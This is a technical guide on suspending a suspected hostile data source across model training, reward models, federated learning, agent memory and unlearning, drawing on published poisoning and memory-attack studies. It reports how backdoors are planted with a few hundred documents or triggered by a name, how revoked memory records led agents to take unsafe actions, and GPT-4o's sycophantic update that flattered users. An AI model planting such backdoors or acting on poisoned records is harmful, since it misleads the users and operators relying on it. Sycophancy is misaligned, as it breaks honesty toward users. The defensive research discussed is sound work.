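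If the company saves the optimiser's state along with the model each weekend, Organisation A's votes from week 29 will still affect the first steps of week 30. Starting with a fresh optimiser each weekend avoids this.

Programs often assemble batches in advance, so a batch prepared before the freeze may still contain A's votes at their old weight. A *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences that some reinforcement-learning systems train on repeatedly, may also contain A's data. The program should therefore look up w when it uses an item, not when it queues or stores it. It can then skip A's items without deleting them.

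A reward model is harder to correct because its weights combine what it learned from every source. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments in which a reward model was trained on a dataset with some preferences reversed, then used to train a chat model. If Organisation A's votes had shaped a reward model in this way, giving them zero weight in later training would not change the reward model's scores. The company would have to pause any training that relies on the reward model while it either retrained that model without A's votes or restored a version from before week 10.

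### Limits on share and limits on number

The company could also cap each source in advance at a fixed share of the training data, but this can fail against backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into each model's training data to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

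One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. When the researchers planted a different behaviour through *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), the number of harmful examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset.

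A cap of 0.001 per cent per source would have allowed about 70 such documents into the smallest model's data and about 1,550 into the largest model's. A percentage cap therefore allows more documents from each source as the dataset grows, while the number an attacker needs stays about the same.

A limit on the number of items does not have this problem, but it has to cover a source's whole lifetime. At 100 votes a week, Organisation A would pass 250 in its third week. The limit also has to cover linked accounts, since someone with ten accounts would otherwise get ten allowances. The right limit depends on the model and the behaviour. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, 100 hostile items were enough to change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about false news.

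Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour, but they did not test whether it would survive the full process of turning a language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a planted behaviour can survive later clean training. They tested models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the behaviour survived more often in the larger ones.

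Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of harmful data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on these lists and 100,000 ordinary ones, with other names or none in the requests, answered in German 72 per cent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

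They suggest that the model has no basis at first for linking the hidden trait to the name rather than the task, because the name and the task always appear together. The ordinary lists show the task without the name, so the model learns to connect the trait with the name. Replacing all the ordinary lists with unrelated instructions and answers did not have this effect.

Limiting the number of Michael's lists still helped in this experiment, because the model needed about 500 of them to learn the trait when they were mixed with 100,000 ordinary lists. But the result means that someone who checks a frozen source by training a test model on its data alone may find nothing. The evidence comes mainly from two small language models and data built for the purpose, so it does not show how often this happens with ordinary sources.

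It also gives the company a reason to keep its source labels out of the training text. If every vote from Organisation A came with the words "Organisation A", the label could have the same effect as the name Michael. The company can store the label in a separate field and never feed it to the model. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before mixing data from different sources, but have not tested this.

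Share does matter for some kinds of harm. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with preference data, in which attackers could not plant a general backdoor if they controlled less than about 5 per cent of the data. Share also affects a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corruption and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ roughly followed a power law:

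Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A share cap therefore limits this kind of damage, but how much it helps depends on a. Halving the corrupted share removes three quarters of the damage if a is 2, but only 29 per cent if a is 0.5.

A partial cap can be the best choice only if harm grows faster than benefit as a source's weight rises. If benefit is proportional to weight, the exponent a must be above 1. Halder and colleagues show that smooth mathematical models of training generally predict an exponent of 2, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. In a simplified model they solved exactly, the exponent could be above or below 1, depending on how plentiful the data were and how often extreme examples occurred. The company would have to measure its own exponent before relying on a partial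 cap.

### Weights that the learner sets itself

In the scheme proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the learning system adjusts w during training. They call it Monitor–Trust–Regulator, after its three parts:

- The monitor tracks the learner's recent behaviour. In the reinforcement-learning tests, it recorded how much the learner's rule for choosing actions changed, whether it kept preferring the same action in the same situation, and how much its uncertainty varied.
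- The trust estimator uses these measurements to divide experiences into a stable and an unstable group. It then sets w to the estimated probability that an experience belongs to the stable group.
- The regulator multiplies each experience's contribution to training by w.

The researchers prefer soft weights as part of a principle they call "calibrated reversibility," which requires that the system be able to raise a weight again when the evidence changes. But changing a weight affects only learning from then on. If the system wrongly gives a sound experience a weight of 0.3, raising the weight later does not supply the missing 0.7 unless someone has kept the data. The learning algorithm in these tests normally discards experiences soon after using them, so the scheme would need a hold buffer to correct such mistakes.

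Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated running robot. Rewards were correct for the first 30 per cent of training. For the next 40 per cent, the program had a 30 per cent chance of replacing each reward with a random number, and then the correct rewards returned. As mentioned earlier, trust fell and later recovered. The scheme reacted less strongly in another test, where the researchers added large random errors that averaged zero and trust stayed at a moderate level.

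The effect on performance was less clear. When the program corrupted rewards at random, the robot's average score over five runs was 854 with the scheme and 805 without it. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 103 with the scheme and 137 without. The worst run improved more, from 383 to 634, and reached 711 with a simpler version of the scheme that monitored only changes in the rule for choosing actions.

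The scheme helped much more when the corruption affected only certain situations, raising the average score from 1,054 to 1,914. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of how it averaged its scores, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

Frequent trust updates made the weights react to ordinary fluctuations, while infrequent ones made the system slow to respond to a real change.

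This design could cap a source's influence automatically, but it is not a full gate because it lacks human review and may not withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Trust also settled above zero during the corruption, so the misleading rewards kept some influence. The scheme assigns weights to experiences, so the company would need a rule for combining them into one weight for each organisation.

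### Suspending clients in federated learning

In federated learning, the server can suspend a client by leaving it out of several rounds. *FairEquityFL* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for connected vehicles that does this automatically. If the shared model's accuracy or error gets much worse over several rounds, the server suspends, for a fixed period, the clients that took part in those rounds. The suspension ends without a review. This rule can penalise a sound client for taking part alongside a bad one.

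The system also limits how many rounds each client can join and makes clients wait between rounds. It recalls clients that it has not selected for a long time. The selection procedure printed in the paper does not check whether these clients are suspended, so anyone implementing it would have to add that check. Otherwise, a long suspension could cause the server to recall the suspended client.

Islam and colleagues measured fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 when participation is equal and falls as it becomes less equal:

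index = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / [n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)]

Here n is the number of clients, and each x is the number of rounds a client joined, adjusted for the quality of its data. In a simulation of handwriting recognition, their system scored 0.816, compared with 0.539 for ordinary federated averaging. The researchers acknowledge that suspensions reduce fairness and accept this in exchange for better performance and security, but do not measure the reduction separately. They also leave open whether the suspended clients were malicious.

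The index can be high even when a few sources are seriously disadvantaged. If the company froze 35 of its 1,000 organisations throughout training and the other 965 took part equally, the index would still be 0.965, assuming equal data quality. It would be the same whether the 35 were hostile or sound.

Excluding clients also gives each remaining client more influence over the shared model, because the server usually renormalises when it averages the remaining updates. If only two of ten updates remain, each of those two clients supplies half of the change to the model. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) addresses this in FedMAST, a system that accepts or rejects each client's update in every round. FedMAST is designed to accept at least five updates and may readmit the least suspicious rejected ones to reach that number. If fewer than three remain, the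 server keeps the old model.

Keeping the old model loses one round of learning, which is usually better than letting one or two doubtful clients control the update. But if an attacker could repeatedly make the server reject most updates, training would stall. The server should therefore alert the operator when it rejects most updates several rounds in a row.

When enough updates remain but the round still looks suspicious, FedMAST uses the middle value for each weight instead of the average. In the earlier example with ten sources, the middle value is 1 however extreme the tenth source's update is. FedMAST also leaves suspicious rounds out of its record of normal behaviour, so that hostile updates do not gradually become part of the standard for judging later ones.

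Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST over 200 rounds, with ten of 100 clients sending updates in each round. Over the last 100 rounds, six kinds of backdoor attack succeeded at most 2.6 per cent of the time on average, against at least 85 per cent under the older defences the researchers chose for comparison. However, FedMAST needs to recognise the same client from one round to the next, and they did not test attackers who return under new identities.

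Depending on the attack, FedMAST also rejected between 4 and 24 per cent of honest updates. Five clients accounted for a third of the wrongful rejections, although they sent only 6.5 per cent of honest updates. The server rejected 69 per cent of what they sent.

Under one attack, the five honest clients that FedMAST rejected most often had a similar mix of image classes in their data to the other clients, so an unusual mix did not explain the rejections. The model's overall accuracy fell only from 95.7 to 95.3 per cent, which would give an operator little reason to investigate.

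A client that has about 70% of its updates rejected is nearly frozen, even though nobody decided to freeze it. The operator can catch such cases by counting each client's rejections and starting a human review when the count passes a set limit.

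## Freezing a source in an agent's memory or search index

Suppose the company's assistant also keeps a shared memory of notes about office suppliers, which it writes from documents and conversations at all 1,000 organisations. When someone asks where to buy printer paper, a search program converts the question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It compares this list with the one stored for each note and adds the text of the ten closest notes to the model's input.

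These notes are easier to freeze than weights because each one stays separate, with its own text, date and source label. If the company hides a note from Organisation A and later restores it, the note works as before. By contrast, Organisation A's votes change the same weights as everyone else's, so no part of any weight belongs to A alone.

The company can also measure a note's effect by hiding the note and asking the same question again. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find the records behind a harmful result. The program repeats the task once for each record the agent had read, leaving that record out, and scores how much less harmful the result becomes. It also looks for records that contradict similar ones.

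In a question-answering test where a fifth of the records were hostile, removing the records with the highest combined scores cut successful attacks on one model from 70 per cent to zero. Removing the same number at random did not help. Unlike the with-and-without test for training data, this method only requires rerunning the agent. It works less well when several records support the same harmful result, because leaving out any one of them may change little.

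### Marks that the search ignores

The obvious way to freeze a record is to mark it as frozen and leave it in place. Many memory systems already mark and keep outdated facts so that users can look up what was true on an earlier date. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether such a mark stops an agent from acting on the fact.

The researchers tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. In each of nine scenarios, they stored a revoked policy that allowed a harmful action and a newer policy that forbade it. One revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. An agent then queried the memory with an ordinary question, received up to ten records, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The researchers ran every scenario ten times with each of nine models, for 810 trials per system. The agent saw the text of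 each record but not its status, which the researchers describe as the standard way to build such applications.

Graphiti returned the marked records with its default settings, and mem0 did so after the researchers switched off its default filter. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario. The researchers attribute this to revoked policies' tendency to have more absolute wording, which similarity-based search favours. On these two systems, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1 per cent. The researchers then repeated the trials with different defences.

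| Defence | How it works | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent reads whatever the memory returns | 43.1% |
| Prompt instruction | The prompt tells the agent to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter | A check blocks the chosen action if it conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
| Filter at the store | The search leaves out records marked as revoked | 0% |

The instruction helped little because nothing in the agent's input showed which policy was superseded. The output filter did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a real filter would not normally have.

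The clearest evidence that the search causes the problem comes from comparing the two mem0 set-ups, which held identical data and differed in only one setting. Agents took no unsafe actions in 810 trials with the default filter on, but took 341 with it off. Choosing a better model is not a reliable substitute for the filter, since the unsafe rate ranged from 15 to 60 per cent across the nine models and did not follow their capability. In five scenarios the prompt forbade the unsafe action, but agents still took it in 12.9 per cent of trials, mostly in a single scenario about deleting backups.

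The study tests superseded policies, not suspended sources, so its 43.1 per cent figure does not estimate how often an agent would follow a frozen source. Every revoked policy had a replacement that contradicted it, which at least gave the agent the correct answer. If Organisation A wrote the only notes on a supplier, the assistant would see nothing to contradict them. But a freeze mark would fail in the same way if the search did not check it and the assistant could not see it.

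### Three ways that revocation failed

None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Shen and colleagues found three kinds of failure:

- The system never recorded the revocation. When the researchers supplied the new policy as ordinary text and left the system to notice the contradiction, cognee, langmem and mem0 kept both policies and marked neither, in all nine scenarios. Graphiti marked the old policy in four scenarios and Zep in six.
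- The system recorded the revocation but hid it from the application. Zep returned revoked records without their status, so an application using Zep could not filter them out.
- The system recorded the revocation and showed it to the application, but the search still returned the record. Graphiti did this by default, and mem0 did it with its filter off.

The company can avoid the first failure by setting the freeze itself instead of relying on a model to detect a change. To avoid the other two, it needs a memory system that shows each record's status or source, and a search that uses this information.

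For systems that hide the status, the researchers built a guard, a program that sits between the agent and its memory. The guard withholds records marked as revoked. If it finds two remaining records that conflict about the same subject, it withholds the older one.

One system supplied no dates, so an early version used the order of the search results to decide which record was older, although that order reflects relevance. The early version therefore withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The final version keeps both records and reports the conflict unless it can establish which is older.

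The final guard is safer but misses more revoked records. On Zep, it only reduced unsafe actions from 364 to 315 in 810 trials, because it caught just four of the 14 revoked records. The company would do better to store a source label with every note than to infer from a note's wording whether it should be frozen.

### Checking every read

With source labels, the company can keep one list of frozen sources and have the search program check it for every question. Adding Organisation A to the list freezes all of its notes at once, and removing it restores them.

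The search has to apply the list before it picks the ten closest notes. If eight of those ten came from Organisation A, filtering afterwards would leave the assistant with only two notes, even though the notes ranked eleventh and twelfth might have been sound.

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026), which proposes a common format for memory systems, reports a similar fault. One search program picked the closest records before checking which agent they belonged to. When the test questions shared a database, other questions' records filled the results, and the check removed them all. Giving each question its own database raised the score on one ten-question test from 0.018 to 0.150.

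The check also has to cover every program that reads the memory. In another experiment on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues had three agents share one memory. The first carried out a task, the second was asked separately which action the policy required, and the third planned for the next request. In runs where the first agent took the unsafe action, the second also chose it 96.3 per cent of the time. With the filter on every agent's searches, none of the three chose it in 810 runs. A second agent's review therefore gives little protection if that agent reads the same unfiltered memory. Human reviewers need to see the frozen notes, so the company should give them a separate view that labels those notes as frozen.

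Blocking actions after the agent has read a revoked policy is less effective than filtering the search. In tests with simulated tools, agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2 per cent of 360 runs. A rule that refused dangerous commands left this rate unchanged, because the agents mostly took actions that the rule did not classify as dangerous. Filtering the search reduced the rate to 2.2 per cent.

### New notes from a frozen source

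Organisation A will probably keep producing notes during the freeze, so the company needs a hold buffer for them. Munirathinam's system has a feature that could serve as one. A program that saves a record can request human approval, and the system then stores the record with a special value in the field that normally holds the deletion time. Searches return only records where that field is empty, so they leave out the new record.

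A reviewer sees the proposed record next to the current contents of the memory. Approving the record clears the field and makes the record visible. Rejecting it deletes it, either permanently or with the option for the operator to restore it. For a frozen source, the company should choose reversible deletion, since a later appeal may depend on the record.

The approval step is off by default, so the company would have to switch it on for Organisation A's notes. Munirathinam plans a later version that lets operators require approval by source without changing every program that saves records. An optional feature approves some writes automatically after a reviewer has made the same decision several times. The company should keep this feature off for a frozen source, because an attacker could submit harmless notes until approval became automatic.

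Reviewing notes one at a time can also miss harm that depends on several of them. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,227 test cases for agents with memory. Automatic checks on each new record worked fairly well against single harmful records, but failed much more often when the harm came from several records together or appeared only in a later situation. A reviewer should therefore see Organisation A's held notes as a group, and the notes should keep their source labels after approval.

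### Records made from other records

A filter on Organisation A's own notes still misses records derived from them. In week 27, Organisation A's staff save a note that Supplier X delivers within a day. In week 28, the assistant summarises notes from 20 organisations and concludes that X is the fastest supplier. In week 29, it uses the summary to recommend X to someone at Organisation B, who agrees. The assistant then saves a memory that B prefers X for urgent orders. In week 30, the company freezes Organisation A.

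| Record | Saved by | Made from | Hidden by a filter on who saved it | Hidden by a filter on every source behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery note | Organisation A | Staff's own account | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of suppliers | The assistant | A's note and notes from 19 other organisations | No | Yes |
| Memory of B's preference | The assistant | The summary and a conversation with B | No | Yes |

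To find the last two records, the company needs their provenance. Each time the assistant saves a record, it can copy the source labels of everything it used. The summary then carries 20 labels, and the memory carries those 20 plus Organisation B's. If the assistant recorded only the immediate parent, the company would have to trace the memory back through the summary, and it couldn't do that if someone had deleted the summary.

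Shen and colleagues measured how much derived records can weaken a filter. When an agent on Graphiti took the unsafe action, the researchers saved its decision in the memory and gave related tasks to new agents. When they saved the decision directly as a record, Graphiti treated it as current in all 356 runs. The filter hid the original policy but not the decision, and new agents took the unsafe action in 71.6 per cent of runs on the first follow-up task and 83.1 per cent on the third. The same filter had reduced unsafe actions to zero when agents saved nothing.

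The effect was much smaller when Graphiti's own process determined which decisions were kept. It stored only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. Unsafe actions under the filter then ranged from 7.5 to 12.8 per cent. The risk therefore depends heavily on what share of its agents' own conclusions a system saves.

Hiding every record with any trace of Organisation A could hide most of a memory that the assistant has repeatedly summarised, even if A is a small source. Suppose, for illustration, that A wrote one in 1,000 of the original notes and that the assistant makes each summary from ten notes chosen at random. About 1 per cent of summaries will include something from A. If the assistant then makes new records from ten summaries each, 9.5 per cent of those records will have A among their sources. After one more round, the figure will be 63 per cent.

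The company can limit this by hiding the summary from week 28 and having the assistant write a new one from the other 19 organisations' notes. If the new summary still ranks Supplier X first, A's note probably made little difference. The company keeps the old summary in case the reviewer restores A.

The memory about Organisation B is harder to deal with. B did agree to use X, but perhaps only because of A's note. Rebuilding cannot separate B's agreement from the note's influence, so a person has to decide what to do with the memory. If the company has also trained a model on the conversation with B, hiding records will not remove the influence already in the model's weights.

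### Removing bad records and keeping sound ones

*PurgeBench*, a test that Munirathinam created alongside *memorywire*, compares ways of cleaning a memory after someone has planted harmful records. It adds 30 hostile entries of five kinds, applies a cleaning procedure and computes a score:

score = [2EU / (E + U)] × R

Here E measures how much of the hostile material the procedure removed, U how much useful memory it kept, and R how well it prevented the harm from returning. Doing nothing makes E zero and wiping the memory makes U zero, so both get an overall score of zero.

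Removing every entry from an untrusted source scored best of the seven procedures, at 0.64, and removed four of the five kinds of hostile entry. A procedure that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because its detectors search for signs of attack and leaked secrets, while the hostile entries looked like plausible facts. This supports labelling entries by source, although the best procedure relies on the operator knowing which sources to distrust. Munirathinam wrote both the system and the benchmark, and acknowledges that the result is a self-evaluation.

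The remaining kind of entry mixed a harmful instruction with a true and useful fact from a trusted source. No automatic procedure removed any of these entries without also destroying good memories. *memorywire*'s cleaning tool hides such entries and leaves them for a person to review. By default, it can also restore whatever it removes.

Before relying on such a tool, the company should check that hiding a record works on its own memory system. *memorywire* cannot delete individual records from cognee, because cognee does not give outside programs the identifier its delete function needs. A delete request therefore leaves the record in memory. With a system like this, the company would need its own filter between the assistant and the memory.

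Agents that clean their own memory often lose sound records. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench*, with 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and language model. Where harmful content had entered the memory, they asked the agent to clean up its memory without naming that content. On average, agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3 per cent of these cases, but kept all the required sound records in only 62.5 per cent. They did both in 56.1 per cent.

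The success rate for doing both ranged from 21 to 93 per cent across the combinations. The best and worst results both came from the same memory system, A-MEM, used with different agent programs. The company therefore cannot tell from the memory system alone how well its assistant will clean its memory. The researchers ran each case only once, and a language model judged the repairs. Its judgements matched those of two human annotators in about 91 per cent of a sample.

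The request was also vaguer than a source freeze, which specifies exactly whose records to hide. Still, these results are a good reason not to let the assistant rewrite or delete notes during a freeze.

### Freezes that spread to innocent records

Some agents have a *graph memory*, which links each record to the people, companies and topics it mentions. A search starts from the names in the question and follows these links, favouring records that are well connected to those names. One source's links can therefore change which records the agent sees from other sources, even if the agent never reads that source's own records. Hiding Organisation A's notes would leave part of its influence in place unless the search also ignored A's links when ranking the remaining notes.

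If the company instead removes records after the search has ranked them, it can also lose records from other sources. In *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested a *provenance gate*, which flags links from a distrusted source and discards any selected record close to those links. In its wider setting, the gate discarded every selected record that shared a person, company or topic with either end of a flagged link. If Organisation A had linked a note to Supplier X, this gate would hide everyone else's notes about Supplier X too.

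The experiments used long conversations between two people, treating one speaker as the user and the other as the distrusted source. Under one attack, the search returned a correct record for 50.1 per cent of questions when the memory had no defence, but only 16.9 per cent with the wider gate. The gate reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers by 17.7 percentage points, while the attack alone reduced it by 2.4.

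The gate did even more damage when there was no attack and it flagged all of the other speaker's links. Without the gate, the five records that the search returned included an average of 39.5 per cent of those needed to answer a question, compared with 0.1 per cent with the gate.

Excluding the other speaker's records and links before the search did less damage, but the share of needed records that the search found still fell to 21.5 per cent. More than half of the questions depended on something the other speaker had said, so this is a severe case of a false freeze. Wrongly freezing one of 1,000 organisations would usually do much less damage.

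A narrower proposed restriction is the own-records rule. When the search runs for one party, it counts another party's link only if the link's author wrote at least one of the records it connects. Organisation A could then link its own notes to Supplier X, but could not link two notes from other organisations. Links that other parties' records also support remain in use. In the same attack, this rule kept a correct record for 58.6 per cent of questions, and it had no measurable drawback when there was no attack. It suits a source that the company has capped or not yet flagged, because it limits the source's effect on other people's records without hiding the source's own records.

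The rule also applies to marks. Fei and colleagues found that one participant could cause Graphiti to mark another participant's facts as expired. An agent that read only unexpired facts then gave wrong answers to 64 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Shen and colleagues recommend a filter that enforces marks, but such a filter lets anyone who can set a mark hide facts from the agent. The company should keep freeze marks separate from the memory's automatic marks, record who set each one, and let only the gate freeze another party's notes.

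## What to do about what was learned before the freeze

The freeze leaves the effect of Organisation A's first 2,000 votes in the assistant's weights. While the reviewer works, the company has to choose which model its users get. It has four main options, three of which depend on *checkpoints*, saved copies of the model.

| Option | Cost | Past influence removed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
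| Leave the model as it is | None | None, though later training may weaken it | Nothing to undo |
| Serve an older checkpoint | Little computation, but users lose everything the model has learned since | All, if the checkpoint is older than the source | Switch back to the newer model |
| Train a second branch without the source | Repeating the training since that checkpoint, and storing two models | All, within that branch | Switch back and catch up |
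| Apply approximate unlearning | Usually far less than retraining | Uncertain | Reload the original weights, if the company kept them |

Leaving the model alone makes sense when the suspected harm is small. The company should not count on later training to repair it, because backdoors can persist through further training, and a network can regain its accuracy while keeping other traces of its early mistakes.

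Serving an older checkpoint has a cost even when the suspicion is right. Let D be the daily harm from what a bad source has already taught the model, and S the daily benefit lost by serving the older version. With p again the chance that the source is bad, the older version is better when

pD > S

If p is 0.26 and D is 10 (illustrative), the company should go back only if the lost learning is worth less than 2.6 units a day. That may well be true for a checkpoint from last week, but it probably isn't for Organisation A, whose checkpoint would be 20 weeks old.

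### Checkpoints and branches

The amount of retraining needed is easier to see in a single long training run than in the weekly ones. Suppose the company trains a new model and saves a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. A source enters at step 62,300, and the monitoring program flags it at step 80,000. The last checkpoint before the source entered is from step 60,000, so removing its influence means replaying 20,000 steps, a quarter of the run so far.

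The source was present for only 17,700 of those steps. The company has to replay the other 2,300 because the source arrived between two checkpoints. It could avoid this by admitting new sources only right after saving a checkpoint. Training programs often keep only the latest few checkpoints to save space. If this program had kept three, the oldest would be from step 70,000, and the company would have no checkpoint from before the source arrived. The optimiser's state has to come from step 60,000 too, since momentum from step 80,000 would carry some of the source's old gradients into the replay.

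The company can start the replay as a second branch and keep the original. Suppose the review lasts for 10,000 training steps. The main branch continues from step 80,000 with the source frozen, the clean branch starts from step 60,000 without the source, and both train at the same speed. The table shows how many steps the chosen model still needs to reach step 90,000, where the run would have been by then without interruption.

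| What trains during the review | Computation during the review | Steps still needed if the freeze was right | Steps still needed if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main branch only | 10,000 steps | 30,000 | 0 |
| Clean branch only | 10,000 steps | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Both | 20,000 steps | 20,000 | 0 |

If the reviewer restores the source, the company switches back to the main branch, trains any steps that branch missed, and adds the data from the hold buffer. If the company has only enough computers to train one branch, training the clean branch gives a shorter expected delay when p is above one half, however long the review takes. When p is 26 per cent, the company should keep training the main branch. Training both would cut the expected delay by 2,600 steps but use 10,000 extra steps of computation, so it is worthwhile only if reducing the delay matters more than saving that computation.

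The company can also remove only part of the source's influence. A patent application from the computer company Dell, reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Management of Inference Models Through Reversion*, describes a system that would show a user the drawbacks of restoring a model fully and of leaving it partly compromised, then carry out the user's choice. The patent office rejected the claims in its first, non-final decision, but the comparison is useful. Returning to step 70,000 would halve the replay to 10,000 steps and leave in place the influence from the source's first 7,700 steps, or 44 per cent of its time in training. That may be acceptable for a faulty sensor that adds a little error at every step, but it is a poor choice against a backdoor. A backdoor may need only a few hundred examples, which the source could have delivered in those first 7,700 steps.

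### How OpenAI withdrew an update

A company can withdraw a whole model quickly if it has kept the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that the company released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model overly agreeable. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the earlier version by the next day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected paying users to have it later that day.

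OpenAI traced part of the problem to user feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

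Freezing individual users would not have fixed this, because the problem was how much weight OpenAI gave to the votes as a whole. Nothing in its account suggests the votes were dishonest. A flag on Organisation A could have a similar cause. If many organisations' votes push the assistant in the same unwanted direction, the company should check its own reward formula before it suspects any of them.

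Withdrawing the update also removed any improvements it had made. OpenAI had intended it to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. Restoring the earlier version gave the company time to work on a repair. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the repair would include changing how the company collects feedback and giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Training in separate shards

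An older method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), limits retraining by splitting the data before training starts. The operator divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs by averaging or voting. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the program saves a checkpoint before each slice. To remove an item, the operator retrains only the model for that item's shard, starting from the checkpoint before the slice that contained the item. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions later work that applied this design to federated learning.

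The saving depends on where each source's data go. If the company spread Organisation A's 2,000 votes at random over 20 shards, each shard would hold about 100, and the company would have to retrain all 20 models. If it assigned each organisation to one shard, it would have to retrain only one model, or about 5 per cent of the total. During the review, it could leave that model out of the average. This would also remove the influence of the 49 other organisations in the shard, but only until the reviewer decided or the company finished a replacement.

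Assigning sources to shards helps much less when many sources are under suspicion. If the 35 flagged organisations from the earlier example were assigned to shards at random, they would affect about 17 of the 20 shards.

Ding, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation*, measured this effect in a simulation with 50 clients. One method they tested, PURGE, divides the data into shards before training. With it, removing one client's data took 11 per cent as much work as full retraining, rising to 65 per cent when several clients held the same kind of data.

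Sharding suits a reward model, since averaging 20 scores is easy. It is less practical for a large chat model, because the company would have to run 20 models for every answer and combine their predictions word by word. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can make it less accurate.

### Rebuilding a federated model from stored updates

In federated learning, the server cannot replay the training by itself because the clients hold the data. It can ask the remaining clients to repeat the affected rounds, but some may be offline or have little computing power. Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, reduce the clients' work by estimating most of what they would have sent. The server uses this formula for each remaining client and round:

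estimated update = stored update + H × (recovered model − stored model)

The stored update is what the client sent in that round of the original training, when the shared model still contained the attackers' influence. The recovered model is the one the server is now rebuilding without the attackers. H is a matrix that describes how the client's update changes when the model changes. It is too large to compute in full, so the server approximates its effect from differences between earlier models and between earlier updates.

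Errors in these estimates build up, so clients still have to send real updates in some rounds. On the paper's default settings, they do so in six of every ten rounds: two at the start, two for correction and two at the end. The reported saving in communication rounds is therefore modest, between 11 and 38 per cent. In the paper's own timings, recovery takes between 0.8 and 2.5 minutes and retraining just over 3 minutes. This makes recovery 1.2 to 3.8 times faster, whereas the abstract claims at least a twentyfold saving in computation.

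In tests on handwritten digits, the recovered and retrained models both reached 80 to 90 per cent accuracy by round 40, while the poisoned model stayed between 10 and 20 per cent.

To use this method, the server must keep each client's updates and the shared model from every round it might want to rebuild. With 40 clients, the approximation of H alone took 180 megabytes of memory for a small network and 500 for a deeper one. A full history for a large model would be much bigger. For example, if each update took 2 gigabytes, 40 clients would produce 8 terabytes over 100 rounds. The server should also keep a suspended client's own updates, so that it can include them again if the reviewer clears the client. Shaaban and colleagues exclude flagged clients from then on and have no such step.

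Stored updates are a privacy risk because someone who has a client's update can sometimes reconstruct part of the data behind it. Li and colleagues point out that earlier recovery methods give the server every client's complete history. Their alternative uses *secret sharing*, which splits each update into pieces held by different clients. A set number of clients must combine their pieces to reconstruct an update, and a smaller group learns nothing about it. This works because approximating H needs only operations that clients can perform on the pieces. However, a reviewer could not examine a suspended client's updates without the help of enough other clients, which makes later investigation harder.

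### Approximate unlearning

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Exact methods, such as retraining without the data, guarantee this result. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights. One approximate method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step on the unwanted data to raise the model's error on it. Another estimates how the weights would differ if the model had never seen the data, then adjusts them by that difference.

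An approximate method should leave the model about as accurate on the removed data as a retrained model would be. Higher accuracy probably means that some influence remains, while lower accuracy means that the method has damaged something the other data would have taught the model anyway. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed 5 per cent of the training images from several image classifiers and measured the classifiers' accuracy. These are the results for one small network on two image collections.

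| | Small photographs: removed images | Small photographs: new images | House numbers: removed images | House numbers: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 100% | 83.2% | 100% | 92.8% |
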